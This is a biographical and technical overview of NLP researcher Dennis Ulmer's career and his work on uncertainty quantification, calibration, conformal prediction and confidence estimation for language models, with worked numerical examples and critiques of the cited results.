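# Dennis Ulmer: career and research on uncertainty in language models

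## Studies, doctorate and posts from Heidelberg to Amsterdam

Dennis Ulmer is a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer systems for human language, and a postdoc at the University of Amsterdam. Ulmer works on uncertainty quantification, which means measuring how far a user can rely on a model's prediction. A language model's wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones, so users who cannot check an answer need another sign that it may be wrong.

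In the doctoral thesis *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), Ulmer gives the example of software that reads text about patients and ranks them by urgency. With a good measure of uncertainty, the software can pass doubtful cases to a person. A confident mistake can leave an urgent case untreated and can also make medical staff lose trust in the software.

### Confidence, calibration and unfamiliar inputs

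A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that is supposed to give the probability that an answer is correct. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the answers with 70% confidence, 70% should be right. Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, write the condition as P(Y = ŷ | P = p̂) = p̂, where ŷ is the model's answer, Y the true answer and p̂ the confidence. A test set rarely has enough answers at any exact value of p̂ to check this directly. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

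ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |accuracy in Bₘ − average confidence in Bₘ|

N is the number of answers and Bₘ is the set of answers in bin m. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with a confidence of 0.6. It gets 45 of the 60 right, so the accuracy is 0.75 and the gap is 0.15. It gets 24 of the 40 right, so the accuracy is 0.6 and there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, where a lower value is better.

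Confidence scores can have a low ECE and still not help a user tell which answers to doubt. The model in the example got 69 out of 100 answers right, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.69 would bring the ECE down to zero without separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures how well scores do that. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, and 0.5 is chance. The constant score gets exactly 0.5, while the original scores get about 0.58, so the original scores are better for finding mistakes despite their worse ECE. *Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) reports a similar result for a baseline that guessed at random, using only the model's overall accuracy on the training questions. On one question set, the baseline had a low ECE of 0.04 but an AUROC of 0.50.

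Much of Ulmer's early work concerns out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the model's training data. The thesis gives the example of a system trained to tell lions from tigers, which should ideally become less confident when shown a picture of a liger, a cross between the two.

Data (aleatoric) uncertainty is doubt that comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, as when a system has to translate "the doctor is here" into Spanish and the doctor's gender isn't given. Model (epistemic) uncertainty is doubt about which model is best. It tends to be large where there are few training examples, because many models then fit them equally well.

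### Heidelberg and the first years in Amsterdam

Ulmer took an undergraduate degree in computational linguistics at Heidelberg University and then a master's degree in artificial intelligence at the University of Amsterdam. According to Ulmer's personal website, Dieuwke Hupkes and Elia Bruni supervised the master's thesis. Ulmer worked on it from January to August 2019, and Willem Zuidema assessed it.

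That thesis, *Recoding latent sentence representations* (Ulmer, 2019), starts with sentences that people tend to misread at first. In "The old man the boat", most people take "the old man" for a person, reach the end without finding a verb, and go back to read "man" as the verb. A recurrent neural network, then a popular design for language models, processes one word at a time and keeps a running summary of the sentence as a list of numbers, called its hidden state. If an early word introduces an error into that state, the standard design has no separate step for correcting it.

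Ulmer's proposal, recoding, adds such a step. At each word, the method computes an error signal and uses its gradient to move the hidden state slightly in the direction that reduces the signal. This correction leaves the network's weights unchanged and runs in both training and testing. One of the signals was surprisal, which is high when the network gave a low probability to the word that came next. Others were based on the network's uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, runs the same input through the network several times, switching off a different random set of units each time, and the method then measures how uncertain the combined predictions are.

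Ulmer reports that recoding had theoretical guarantees and an appealing intuition but brought only minor improvements over an ordinary recurrent network, and attributes this partly to difficulties in putting the idea into practice. Still, it was Ulmer's first research on uncertainty, which it used to correct a model internally. The later work mostly leaves the model unchanged and tries to warn its users.

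Two workshop papers from the same period (2019) examine how recurrent networks process a sequence. In *Assessing incrementality in sequence-to-sequence models*, Ulmer, Hupkes and Bruni (2019) took up the view from psycholinguistics that people build up the meaning of a sentence continuously as they hear it. They trained 15 plain recurrent networks and 15 with attention, which gives a network access to its earlier hidden states while it produces output. The task was to turn commands such as "jump thrice and look" into a series of moves.

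The paper proposes three measures, including the integration ratio, which compares two runs of the network at each word. The first run uses the current word with a blank history, and the second uses the real history with a blank word. The ratio is the first result's distance from the real hidden state divided by the second's, averaged over the sentence. It is below 1 if the current word dominates the hidden state and above 1 if the history does. The history dominated in both groups, though less strongly in the networks with attention. This fits the paper's conjecture that attention removes the pressure to store a whole sentence, since the network can return to earlier states.

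The results of the other two measures were less clear. Simple classifiers recovered earlier words from the hidden states about equally well in both groups, which the paper attributes to short test sequences, 6.8 tokens on average. When the same pair of words appeared in different commands, the networks with attention unexpectedly produced the more similar hidden states. The paper suggests that this is because a plain network has to compress everything it has read so far into one state, so different beginnings lead to different states. None of the measures has a known ideal value, so although they can show that two designs differ on one small artificial task, a higher or lower score does not by itself mean better language processing.

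The other 2019 paper, *On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks*, had five equal first authors: Joris Baan, Jana Leible, Mitja Nikolaus, David Rau and Ulmer. According to the abstract on Ulmer's ACL Anthology page, it compares networks with identical architectures, some of which received extra training on where to direct their attention. The networks with extra training learned more compositional solutions, meaning that they combined the parts of the input by rule, and developed small groups of neurons with specific functions.

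### Pacmed and the doctorate in Copenhagen

Ulmer next worked with Giovanni Cinà at Pacmed, a company that develops AI for medicine. In a 2020 workshop study, he, Cinà and Lotta Meijerink tested uncertainty estimates on patient data. In a 2021 paper, he and Cinà looked for a mathematical reason why such estimates can fail.

Ulmer did the doctorate in the NLPnorth group at the IT University of Copenhagen. Christian Hardmeier was the main supervisor, and Jes Frellsen of the Technical University of Denmark was the second. In the thesis acknowledgements, Ulmer thanks Natalie Schluter for making it possible to start the PhD and for "taking a chance on me". Ulmer also refers there to "the last three and a half years". The thesis is dated June 2024, which suggests a start around the turn of 2020 to 2021. Ulmer also belonged to the Pioneer Centre for Artificial Intelligence, a Danish research centre.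 The centre's profile *Dennis Ulmer* lists Ulmer in the Speech and Language group, which Hardmeier led with Isabelle Augenstein.

The thesis argues that NLP took up uncertainty quantification after it was already established in research on images and tabular data, and that the methods from that research do not simply carry over to language. Most of the world's more than 7,000 languages have little text to train on, a speaker can put the same idea in many ways, and the words in a sentence depend on one another, whereas many statistical methods assume independent observations.

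Seven publications make up the core of the thesis. Three are about estimating the uncertainty of classifiers, two are about generated text, and two are about uncertainty in the research process itself. Training the same neural network twice from different random starting points usually gives two different scores, so a new method can look better than an old one by luck. In 2022, Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen released deep-significance, a software package to make statistical tests of such differences easier. Its main test, almost stochastic order, compares the whole distribution of scores from repeated runs, while many papers compare only averages or best results. In the same year, Ulmer and seven co-authors collected recommendations on data, code and analysis in *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research*. An earlier version won an outstanding paper award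 at a workshop on evaluation standards at ICLR 2022, a major machine learning conference.

Some of Ulmer's work from the doctoral period is not part of the thesis. With 18 co-authors, Ulmer wrote a review of research on generalization, a model's ability to handle cases that were not in its training data. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the review in 2023, with Hupkes, Ulmer's former master's supervisor, as first author.

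### Lisbon, Amazon and Parameter Lab

Several of Ulmer's later doctoral papers came from collaborations outside Denmark. Ulmer worked with André Martins at the Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon on conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of candidate answers designed to contain the right one at a chosen rate. Two papers followed in 2024. Ulmer wrote one with Martins and Chrysoula Zerva on choosing the next word of a text. The other, with António Farinhas as first author, was on controlling errors other than leaving out the right answer.

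Ulmer collaborated with Elman Mansimov at Amazon Web Services. In *Bootstrapping LLM-based Task-Oriented Dialogue Agents via Self-Talk* (2024), Ulmer, Mansimov and colleagues had language models produce their own training conversations. Ulmer did the work during an internship at Amazon, according to a footnote in the paper.

The third collaboration, with Seong Joon Oh at Parameter Lab, produced APRICOT, a method for estimating a language model's confidence from its text alone, and TRAP, a paper with Martin Gubri as first author. TRAP presents a test for developers who suspect that someone else's chat application is secretly running on their language model. The test adds a specially constructed string of text to a prompt, so that the developer's model gives an answer fixed in advance while other models give random ones. It recognized the right model more than 95% of the time after a single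 exchange, with false alarms in under 0.2% of cases. TRAP has little to do with uncertainty, but like APRICOT it has to work on a black-box model, whose users see its output but not its weights or internal states.

Ulmer co-organised the first Workshop on Uncertainty-Aware NLP (UncertaiNLP), held at the 2024 conference of the European Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics in St. Julian's, Malta. Ulmer edited the proceedings with eight other researchers, of whom Raúl Vázquez was the first-named editor. Two of the others had written papers with Ulmer before. Joris Baan co-wrote the 2019 paper on compositionality, and Barbara Plank co-wrote the recommendations on experimental standards. The workshop's third edition, in 2026, included a paper Ulmer co-wrote on evaluating confidence estimates.

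### The defence and the return to Amsterdam

The thesis had three examiners: Leon Derczynski of the IT University of Copenhagen and NVIDIA, Ole Winther of the Technical University of Denmark, and Mário Figueiredo of the Instituto Superior Técnico. Ulmer defended it successfully on 27 September 2024.

On 1 November 2024 Ulmer started a postdoctoral position with Ivan Titov at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC), where Ulmer had written the master's thesis five years earlier. Part of Ulmer's research there is about how models express doubt in words. Ulmer gave a seminar on that subject in November 2025, and ILLC's notice *Computational Linguistics Seminar, Dennis Ulmer* (2025) lists the speaker as a member of the institute. With Titov and Athina Kyriakou, Ulmer has also studied whether a confidence estimator trained on one language works in others.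 Their paper, from May 2026, is the latest dated evidence of the Amsterdam affiliation.

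## When classifiers are confident about unfamiliar data

Most of Ulmer's research from 2020 to 2023 was about classifiers, which assign inputs to fixed categories. A classifier has to assign a category even when an input is unlike anything in its training data. Ulmer's studies found that a classifier's uncertainty often doesn't rise for such inputs, and examined why.

### Intensive-care patients

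In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained classifiers to predict from the first 48 hours of measurements whether an intensive-care patient would die in hospital. They used records of 21,139 stays at a hospital in Boston and 38,072 stays at various US hospitals.

Some of the methods they compared measure the uncertainty of a single network. Others combine several predictions, for example from Monte Carlo dropout or from an ensemble of separately trained networks, whose disagreement is a sign of uncertainty. The study also included two simple models that only measure how typical a patient's data are, without predicting death. Most of the classifiers predicted deaths about equally well, with an AUROC of around 0.84.

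To imitate corrupted data, the researchers multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. They measured AUROC, which here is the probability that a corrupted record gets a higher uncertainty than an ordinary one. As the factor grew, most classifiers became more confident, and their AUROC fell well below the chance level of 0.5.

The two models of typical data and two of the classifiers did not follow this trend. One of these classifiers was the anchored ensemble, which keeps its networks different from one another by tying each to its own random set of weights. The other was Bayes-by-backprop, which learns a probability distribution for each weight. This was hardly a success for Bayes-by-backprop, though, because its AUROC for predicting deaths in Boston was only 0.63. According to the paper, it may not have learned the task properly.

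In another test, the researchers left a group of patients out of training, such as emergency admissions or people with thyroid disorders, and checked whether uncertainty was higher for that group. In the Boston data this worked only for newborns. This is weaker evidence against the classifiers than the result on corrupted data, because even the models of typical data failed to detect many of the groups. In the data from multiple US hospitals, patients with planned admissions differed significantly from the rest on 81% of the features, but they were mixed in among the other patients in a plot of the data. With thousands of patients, even a small average difference can be statistically significant, so many of these groups may not have been very unfamiliar.

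Leaving a group of patients out of the training data can still be dangerous. When emergency admissions in Boston were left out, the AUROC for predicting their deaths was between 0.71 and 0.75 for every method except Bayes-by-backprop, which did far worse. The models' uncertainty estimates were barely better than guessing at identifying these patients. Part of the drop in performance probably comes from having few patients left to learn from, since emergency patients made up 87% of the data.

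### Why a ReLU network can stay confident

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020), which appeared at a conference in 2021, gives a mathematical explanation for results like the one on corrupted data. The explanation applies to networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero.

For any pattern of active and inactive units, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, f(x) = Vx + a, where x is the list of input features and f(x) is the list of class scores. Each entry of V is a slope, the change in one class's score when one feature increases by 1. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into regions, each with its own V and a.

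The proof takes an input and multiplies one of its features by an ever larger factor. There are finitely many regions and each is convex, so a straight path can't return to a region it has left and must eventually stay in one that stretches to infinity. If V has no zero entries there, every class score goes to plus or minus infinity at a constant rate. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between scores and flattens out when these are large, so the class probabilities converge to fixed values. If the feature also has a different slope for each class, the probability of one class converges to 1.

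Suppose classes A and B have scores of x and 0.5x + 1 in the last region. The difference is 0.5x − 1, so the softmax gives A a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−(0.5x − 1)). Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread, and its maximum for two classes is 0.693.

| x | Score difference | Probability of A | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.582 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.090 |
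| 20 | 9 | 0.9999 | 0.001 |
| 40 | 19 | 1.0000 | 0.000 |

If x never went above 4 in the training data, that data provides no evidence about an input with x = 40, yet the network gives A a probability close to 1.

The main theorem extends the argument to ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. Each network's probabilities converge, so any measure computed from them does too. The theorem covers the highest class probability, the variance between predictions, the entropy of the average prediction, and mutual information, which is meant to isolate model uncertainty.

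Convergence alone doesn't make an ensemble overconfident. If one of two networks tends to a probability of 1 for class A and the other to a probability of 1 for class B, their average is 0.5 and the entropy stays at its maximum. The theorem shows that uncertainty eventually stops changing with distance, but the level it settles at depends on how much the networks disagree. This fits the anchored ensemble's better results on the hospital data.

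The proof has other limits. It only covers moving an input along one feature at a time, and its condition on V can fail, for instance where the boundary between two classes runs parallel to that feature. In one of the paper's toy examples, about 6.3% of the plotted points had a zero in V. The proof also requires features that can grow without limit, which words can't do. Ulmer and Cinà leave open whether the result holds for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models. In *Prior and Posterior Networks*, Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021) mention an objection by Pearce and colleagues, who argue that intuitions from examples with few dimensions can mislead, and that in practice unfamiliar data with many dimensions tend to land in regions of higher uncertainty.

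### Text classifiers with little training data

Whether text classifiers have the same problem was therefore a question for experiments. Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, compared eight methods on three languages and cut each training set to several sizes:

| Language | Task | Training sentences | Unfamiliar test data |
|---|---|---|---|
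| English | Recognizing what a voice command asks for | 10,000 to 15,000 | Commands outside the known categories |
| Danish | Finding names in news | 1,000 to 4,000 | Tweets |
| Finnish | Labelling parts of speech | 5,000 to 10,000 | Hospital records, online forums, tweets, poetry |

Five of the methods used LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, trained from scratch. The other three adapted BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. The researchers released their implementations as a software package, nlp-uncertainty-zoo.

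The study tested whether uncertainty was higher on the unfamiliar test set and whether it was higher where the model did worse. It measured the second with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if ranking the words by uncertainty gives the same order as ranking them by the model's loss, a measure of its error, and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The table shows results for four of the methods on Danish with the largest training set, using whichever uncertainty measure worked best in each case. Variational BERT uses Monte Carlo dropout, and DDU BERT models how typical an input's internal representation is.

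| Method | AUROC, tweets against news | τ on news | τ on tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single LSTM | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| LSTM ensemble | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Variational BERT | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| DDU BERT | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.25 |

The BERT models were far better than the LSTMs at telling tweets from news. But within the tweets, BERT's uncertainty was a much weaker guide to its errors than before, while the LSTMs' uncertainty remained about as informative. BERT would be the better choice here for a system that only has to detect a new kind of text, but the LSTMs would be better for finding the doubtful words in it.

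BERT's advantage in detecting unfamiliar text didn't extend to the other languages. The LSTM ensemble had the highest AUROC on both English (0.92, against 0.88 for DDU BERT) and Finnish (only 0.67).

Surprisingly, on the Danish tweets, uncertainty tracked errors best in the models with the least training data. The effect was weaker in the other languages and didn't apply to every measure, since with more Danish data, BERT models became better at telling tweets from news. The Danish test set had only 109 tweets. Each language also came with a different task, so the study can't separate the effect of the language from that of the task. The evidence for whole sentences is harder to use because many of the correlations are negative, and the paper's interpretation of the minus sign contradicts its definition of τ.

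Ulmer and colleagues speculate that adapting a pretrained model to a task makes it gradually lose features that would have produced higher uncertainty. The 2021 survey contains a similar hypothesis. A network that learns to tell cats from dogs doesn't need to represent wheels, so it may treat a car as an animal with a few features missing. Neither paper tests the idea directly. If it is right, a better formula for uncertainty won't be enough, because the network will have lost the information the formula needs.

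### Evidential deep learning

Suppose a classifier gives each of three classes a probability of one third. The input may be a borderline case, or the network may have learned nothing relevant to it. An ensemble can help distinguish these two cases, but it requires training many networks. Evidential deep learning, the subject of a survey by Ulmer and colleagues published in its final form in 2023, tries to distinguish them with one network and a single pass.

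The network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. For each class k, it produces a positive number αₖ, and the predicted probability of that class is αₖ / α₀, where α₀ is the sum of all the αs. The αs work like counts of evidence. With three classes and values of (1, 1, 1), every set of class probabilities is equally plausible, which indicates no evidence. With (20, 20, 20), the predicted probabilities are still one third each, but the distribution is concentrated around them, which suggests a borderline case.

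The survey illustrates the advantage with measurements of three species of iris. For a flower far from all the training examples, an evidential network gave a nearly flat distribution. An ensemble of 50 networks and a network with Monte Carlo dropout both favoured two of the species.

Ordinary training does not teach a network to behave this way, because a label gives the right class but not the amount of evidence the network should output. With the expected squared error, a common training objective, the output (1, 1, 1) has a loss of 0.83 and (20, 20, 20) has a loss of 0.68, whichever class is correct. The network can therefore lower its loss by outputting more evidence, without learning anything about the input. Designers add a penalty that pulls the αs towards a flat distribution, but then the amount of evidence depends partly on the strength of the penalty.

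Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman formally criticized such losses in 2022. Model uncertainty should disappear as the amount of data grows, and they showed that many of the usual losses don't guarantee this. The survey accepts the point and lists theoretical guarantees as an open problem.

Besides learning from labels, some methods train on unfamiliar examples and reward a flat distribution for them, but no collection of examples can cover every kind of unfamiliar input. The survey cites a study by Kopetzki and colleagues in which several evidential models became worse at detecting unfamiliar data after small, deliberate changes to the inputs. Other methods add a model of how common an input's internal representation is, but that model can use only the features that the network has kept.

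Ulmer and colleagues still call evidential deep learning a viable option and suggest combining it with methods that use several networks. That seems fair if the method is used as a low-compute warning signal that developers have tested on their own data. The criticism by Bengs and co-authors is a good reason not to interpret α₀ literally as an amount of evidence.

### Comparing methods over repeated runs

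Random variation between runs makes comparisons like these difficult. In the Danish experiments, one LSTM method had an average AUROC of 0.65 for telling tweets from news, with a standard deviation of 0.17 over five runs. A single run could therefore have made the method look very good or no better than chance.

In the thesis, Ulmer takes an example from Dror and colleagues, who compared two training algorithms, Adam and RMSprop, on labelling parts of speech. They had thousands of runs with different settings and random starting points:

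| Accuracy | Adam | RMSprop |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.9224 | 0.9190 |
| Median | 0.9319 | 0.9349 |
| Worst run | 0.1746 | 0.1420 |
| Best run | 0.9556 | 0.9573 |

Adam does better on the mean and the worst run, and RMSprop does better on the median and the best run. A researcher could pick whichever number supports the algorithm they prefer.

The almost stochastic order test, which Dror and colleagues proposed for deep learning and which Ulmer's deep-significance package implements, compares the two sets of scores at every rank. Method A is better without qualification if its worst run beats B's worst, its median beats B's median, and so on all the way up. Real results rarely look like that, so the test measures how far they depart from it:

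ε = (sum of squared differences where A is behind) / (sum of all squared differences)

Suppose A scores 70, 80 and 90 in three runs, and B scores 72, 76 and 80. The differences are −2, 4 and 10, so ε = 4 / (4 + 16 + 100) ≈ 0.03. A value of 0 means A is never behind, and 1 means it is never ahead. Since a few runs may be unrepresentative, the test resamples the scores to calculate a cautious upper bound on ε. A counts as better only if this bound is below a threshold, which Ulmer recommends setting at 0.2.

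In simulations with two identical methods, the test gave false positives no more often than standard tests did, and its false positive rate fell as the number of runs grew. The tradeoff is that it misses more real differences.

*Experimental Standards*, the award-winning paper with recommendations for NLP research, treats such tests as one part of a larger problem. Its advice includes:

- reporting the mean and standard deviation over several runs, with a significance test or a Bayesian analysis
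- publishing the code, the model's predictions, and the settings that researchers tried as well as the ones they chose
- releasing each annotator's labels separately, because people often disagree about language for good reasons
- using several evaluation measures, and checking that the dataset is large enough to support the conclusion

Researchers also need to say what kind of unfamiliar data they tested on. The 2023 review in *Nature Machine Intelligence* offers a taxonomy that sorts generalization experiments by motivation, type of generalization, and the type, source and location of the data shift.

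Repeated training is hardly possible with large language models, since few laboratories can afford to train one even once. Ulmer instead tried varying how the models were used. In a test on trivia questions, a single evaluation gave an accuracy of 0.51 for OLMo, 0.49 for MPT and 0.37 for Mistral, three open models of about the same size. Ulmer then had the models answer each question five times, with randomly chosen prompt wordings, example questions and text generation settings. OLMo still came first, with 0.40, but Mistral now beat MPT by 0.33 to 0.30. Of the comparisons Ulmer tried, varying all three factors together seemed to give the clearest ranking under the almost stochastic order test.

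## Measuring confidence in generated text

Unlike a classifier, a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many different texts can be right. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.4, "It's Paris" 0.3 and "The capital is Paris" 0.2. None of these is high, but all three give the same answer, and their probabilities add up to 0.9. Longer texts also tend to have lower probabilities, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A text of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a probability of only 0.12.

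Baan, Daheim and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, examine where this variety comes from. Ulmer is one of the paper's four joint first authors. Their scheme, the "double triangle of language production", follows a speaker from input to output:

- The speaker works out what the input means. "I have a date" may be about a fruit or an appointment.
- The speaker decides what to say. People with different backgrounds will answer a question about keeping guns at home differently, while a translator has little choice of content.
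- The speaker chooses the words, for instance between two synonyms.

A measure of confidence in an answer should ignore differences in wording that don't change the meaning. The paper cites Kuhn and colleagues, who grouped a model's answers by meaning and found that the spread over these groups predicted errors better than the spread over wordings.

Baan and colleagues also criticize the usual division into data and model uncertainty, which assumes that data uncertainty is irreducible and model uncertainty is reducible. They treat source and reducibility as separate dimensions. For example, vague instructions to annotators cause variation in the data that clearer instructions would reduce. Conversely, they argue that a developer cannot reduce uncertainty about a network's weights without representing it. This example is less convincing, since more training data would narrow the range of plausible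 weights even if the developer did not represent that uncertainty.

The distinction is useful because a system could ask a clarifying question if the input is ambiguous and decline to answer if the topic is unfamiliar. But the paper offers no method for telling these sources of uncertainty apart, and the two methods Ulmer published next do not distinguish them either. One produces a set of candidate tokens and the other a single confidence score.

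### Conformal prediction for the next token

Conformal prediction uses a calibration set of examples with known answers. Each example gets a score that is high if the model did badly on it. To produce a set of answers that contains the right one 90% of the time, the method finds a threshold that about 90% of the scores stay below, then returns every candidate answer that scores below it. The guarantee holds only if the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect their joint distribution. Text breaks this condition because each token depends on the ones before it.

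Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, build on a weighted version of conformal prediction by Barber and colleagues. Their method chooses a new threshold for every token:

1. Before generating anything, run the model over texts whose continuations are known. At each position, save the hidden state and a score, which is the total probability of the correct token and all the tokens that the model ranked above it.
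2. During generation, retrieve the 100 saved hidden states closest to the current one.
3. Give each neighbour k a weight wₖ = exp(−dₖ² / τ), where dₖ is its distance and τ controls how fast the weight falls.
4. Find the smallest threshold q for which the weights of the neighbours with scores up to q, divided by 1 plus the sum of all the weights, come to at least 0.9.
5. Go down the list of possible tokens from the most probable one until their total probability reaches q, and sample the next token from these.

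Suppose 19 neighbours have a weight of 1 and the rest are too far away to count. Each contributes 1/20, so the threshold has to cover 18 of them to reach 0.9. If the 18th lowest score is 0.85 and the most probable next tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the set contains the first three. If the weights add up to less than 9, no threshold can reach 0.9, and the set includes the whole vocabulary. Contexts unlike anything in the saved data can therefore produce very large sets.

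The researchers tested the method on translation and continuing web text. To measure coverage, they fed the model the correct text so far and checked whether the set contained the correct next token. The table gives results for the smaller model in each task, with a coverage target of 90%. Nucleus sampling adds tokens from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold. Conformal nucleus sampling, by Ravfogel and colleagues, calibrates that threshold separately for different levels of entropy.

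| Method | Coverage, German to English | Average set, share of vocabulary | Coverage, web text | Average set, share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 92.1% | 48% | 89.1% | 5% |
| Conformal nucleus sampling | 99.5% | 94% | 99.1% | 90% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.3% | 17% | 94.3% | 17% |

The new method's translation sets are much smaller than those of the other two methods, but it misses the target by almost 7 percentage points. In another of the paper's experiments, the same translation model reached 94% coverage with sets containing 31% of the vocabulary. The difference may come from τ, which the researchers tuned with a random search. On web text, nucleus sampling came close to 90% coverage with far smaller sets, but its coverage was less even. When the researchers grouped predictions by set size, nucleus sampling's worst group had 71% coverage, against 80% for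 the new method. With a larger model, the figures were 0% and 83%.

Ulmer and colleagues also added random noise to the models' internal representations, to imitate unfamiliar data for which the correct text was still known. Conformal nucleus sampling returned nearly the whole vocabulary. The sets from nucleus sampling hardly changed in size, and their coverage on web text fell. The nearest-neighbour method's sets grew, especially on web text, and their coverage stayed close to the target. This result is the best evidence for the method, although random noise is only a rough imitation of a new topic or style.

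In translation, however, the new method's sets tended to be smaller when the model's probabilities were more spread out, with a correlation of −0.14 without noise and −0.45 with the most noise. Ulmer and his co-authors interpret this as a sign that the neighbours contribute additional information. The negative correlation also makes set size harder to interpret as a measure of uncertainty.

The new method had a tiny effect on translation quality. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, the smaller German-to-English model scored 27.65 with the new method and 27.63 with nucleus sampling. Beam search, which looks for a highly probable sentence instead of sampling, scored 28.53. The sampling methods used a setting that almost always selects the most probable token, so the choice of candidate set could hardly matter.

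The theoretical guarantee is weaker than the word suggests:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σₖ w̃ₖ εₖ

Here α is the permitted error rate, w̃ₖ is a neighbour's normalized weight and εₖ measures how much its distribution differs from that of the new case. Nobody can compute εₖ for real text, so a developer has to test how far coverage may fall. The original proof also assumes that the weights don't depend on the data, but here they do. Retrieval at every token slows generation, and the method needs the model's internal states. Coverage applies only to the next token of a reference text, so even perfect coverage wouldn't establish that a finished sentence is true.

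Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, extend the weighting to other kinds of error. If an item has ten correct labels, missing one is less serious than missing all ten, but coverage counts both as failures. Their method instead limits the expected value of a loss, such as the share of correct labels that a set leaves out. The guarantee again includes a penalty for changes in the data, which disappears if the data are exchangeable.

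In a simulation where the relation between inputs and labels changed abruptly twice, ordinary risk control had an average loss of 0.246, above the target of 0.20. Giving recent examples more weight reduced the loss to 0.196. The gain on real questions was small. Giving similar questions more weight reduced the average number of candidate answers per question from 24.6 to 23.0 at the same loss.

### APRICOT

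Ulmer's work with Parameter Lab addressed black-box models, whose users the conformal method cannot help. *TRAP* (2024) identifies such a model from its replies, and APRICOT, short for "auxiliary prediction of confidence targets", uses the replies to estimate how likely each one is to be right.

APRICOT trains a small second model, the calibrator, to predict the confidence of the target model. The developer collects the target model's answers to thousands of questions and marks them right or wrong. An embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a clustering algorithm groups similar questions. One real cluster contains three questions about how many fluid ounces are in an imperial pint or a fraction of one. The target model's accuracy in a cluster becomes the training target for every question in it. The calibrator reads a question and the target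 model's answer, and training minimizes

(p̂ᵢ − accuracy in the cluster of question i)²

where p̂ᵢ is the predicted confidence. If the target model got 7 out of 10 questions in a cluster right, the target is 0.7. Predicting 0.9 costs (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04, and predicting 0.7 costs nothing. The idea comes from ECE, but ECE groups answers by confidence, which a black-box model doesn't provide, so APRICOT groups them by topic.

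Most clusters contain only three questions, so many targets are 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. These targets are noisy. A model that is right 70% of the time on a topic has about a one in three chance of getting all three questions right, which would produce a target of 1. The calibrator can average out some of this noise because it learns from thousands of questions. Small clusters may even help, since each answer determines a third of its own target. In a large cluster, right and wrong answers would have almost the same target, so the calibrator would learn little about how to tell them apart.

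Ulmer and colleagues tested APRICOT on Vicuna v1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, using trivia questions from TriviaQA and questions about passages from CoQA. The baselines were the probability of the generated text, a rescaled version of that probability, and verbalized confidence, which is a confidence level the model generates in words or as a percentage. The table shows AUROC.

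| Target model and questions | APRICOT | Best baseline | APRICOT, question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Vicuna, CoQA | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5, CoQA | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

APRICOT had the highest AUROC in all four cases. The best baseline in each case used text probabilities, which many providers withhold. Verbalized confidence, the only baseline that works for any black-box model, reached an AUROC of at most 0.63. The comparison leaves out methods that generate several answers and check whether they agree. The paper notes that these methods require more computation, but a developer still can't tell from the results whether they would have been more accurate.

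A calibrator trained directly on whether each answer was right had an equally high AUROC on CoQA and only a slightly lower one for Vicuna on TriviaQA (0.81), so clustering was not the main reason for the high AUROC. Clustering made a larger difference to calibration. For Vicuna on CoQA, for example, it lowered the ECE from 0.16 to 0.04.

Verbalized confidence sometimes had a lower ECE than APRICOT. On TriviaQA, the percentages GPT-3.5 gave had an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.06 for APRICOT, but their AUROC was only 0.63. GPT-3.5 got 85% of these questions right, so a constant confidence of 85% would also have had a low ECE.

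Other low ECE values look unreliable. When Vicuna stated its confidence in words on CoQA, the ECE was 0.00, but the AUROC was 0.48, and only 66% of the replies contained a usable statement. The paper gives a Brier score of 0.45 for the same test, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. With ten equal bins and an ECE of zero, the Brier score can't be much above 0.30, so the reported ECE and Brier score can't both be correct for the same set of answers.

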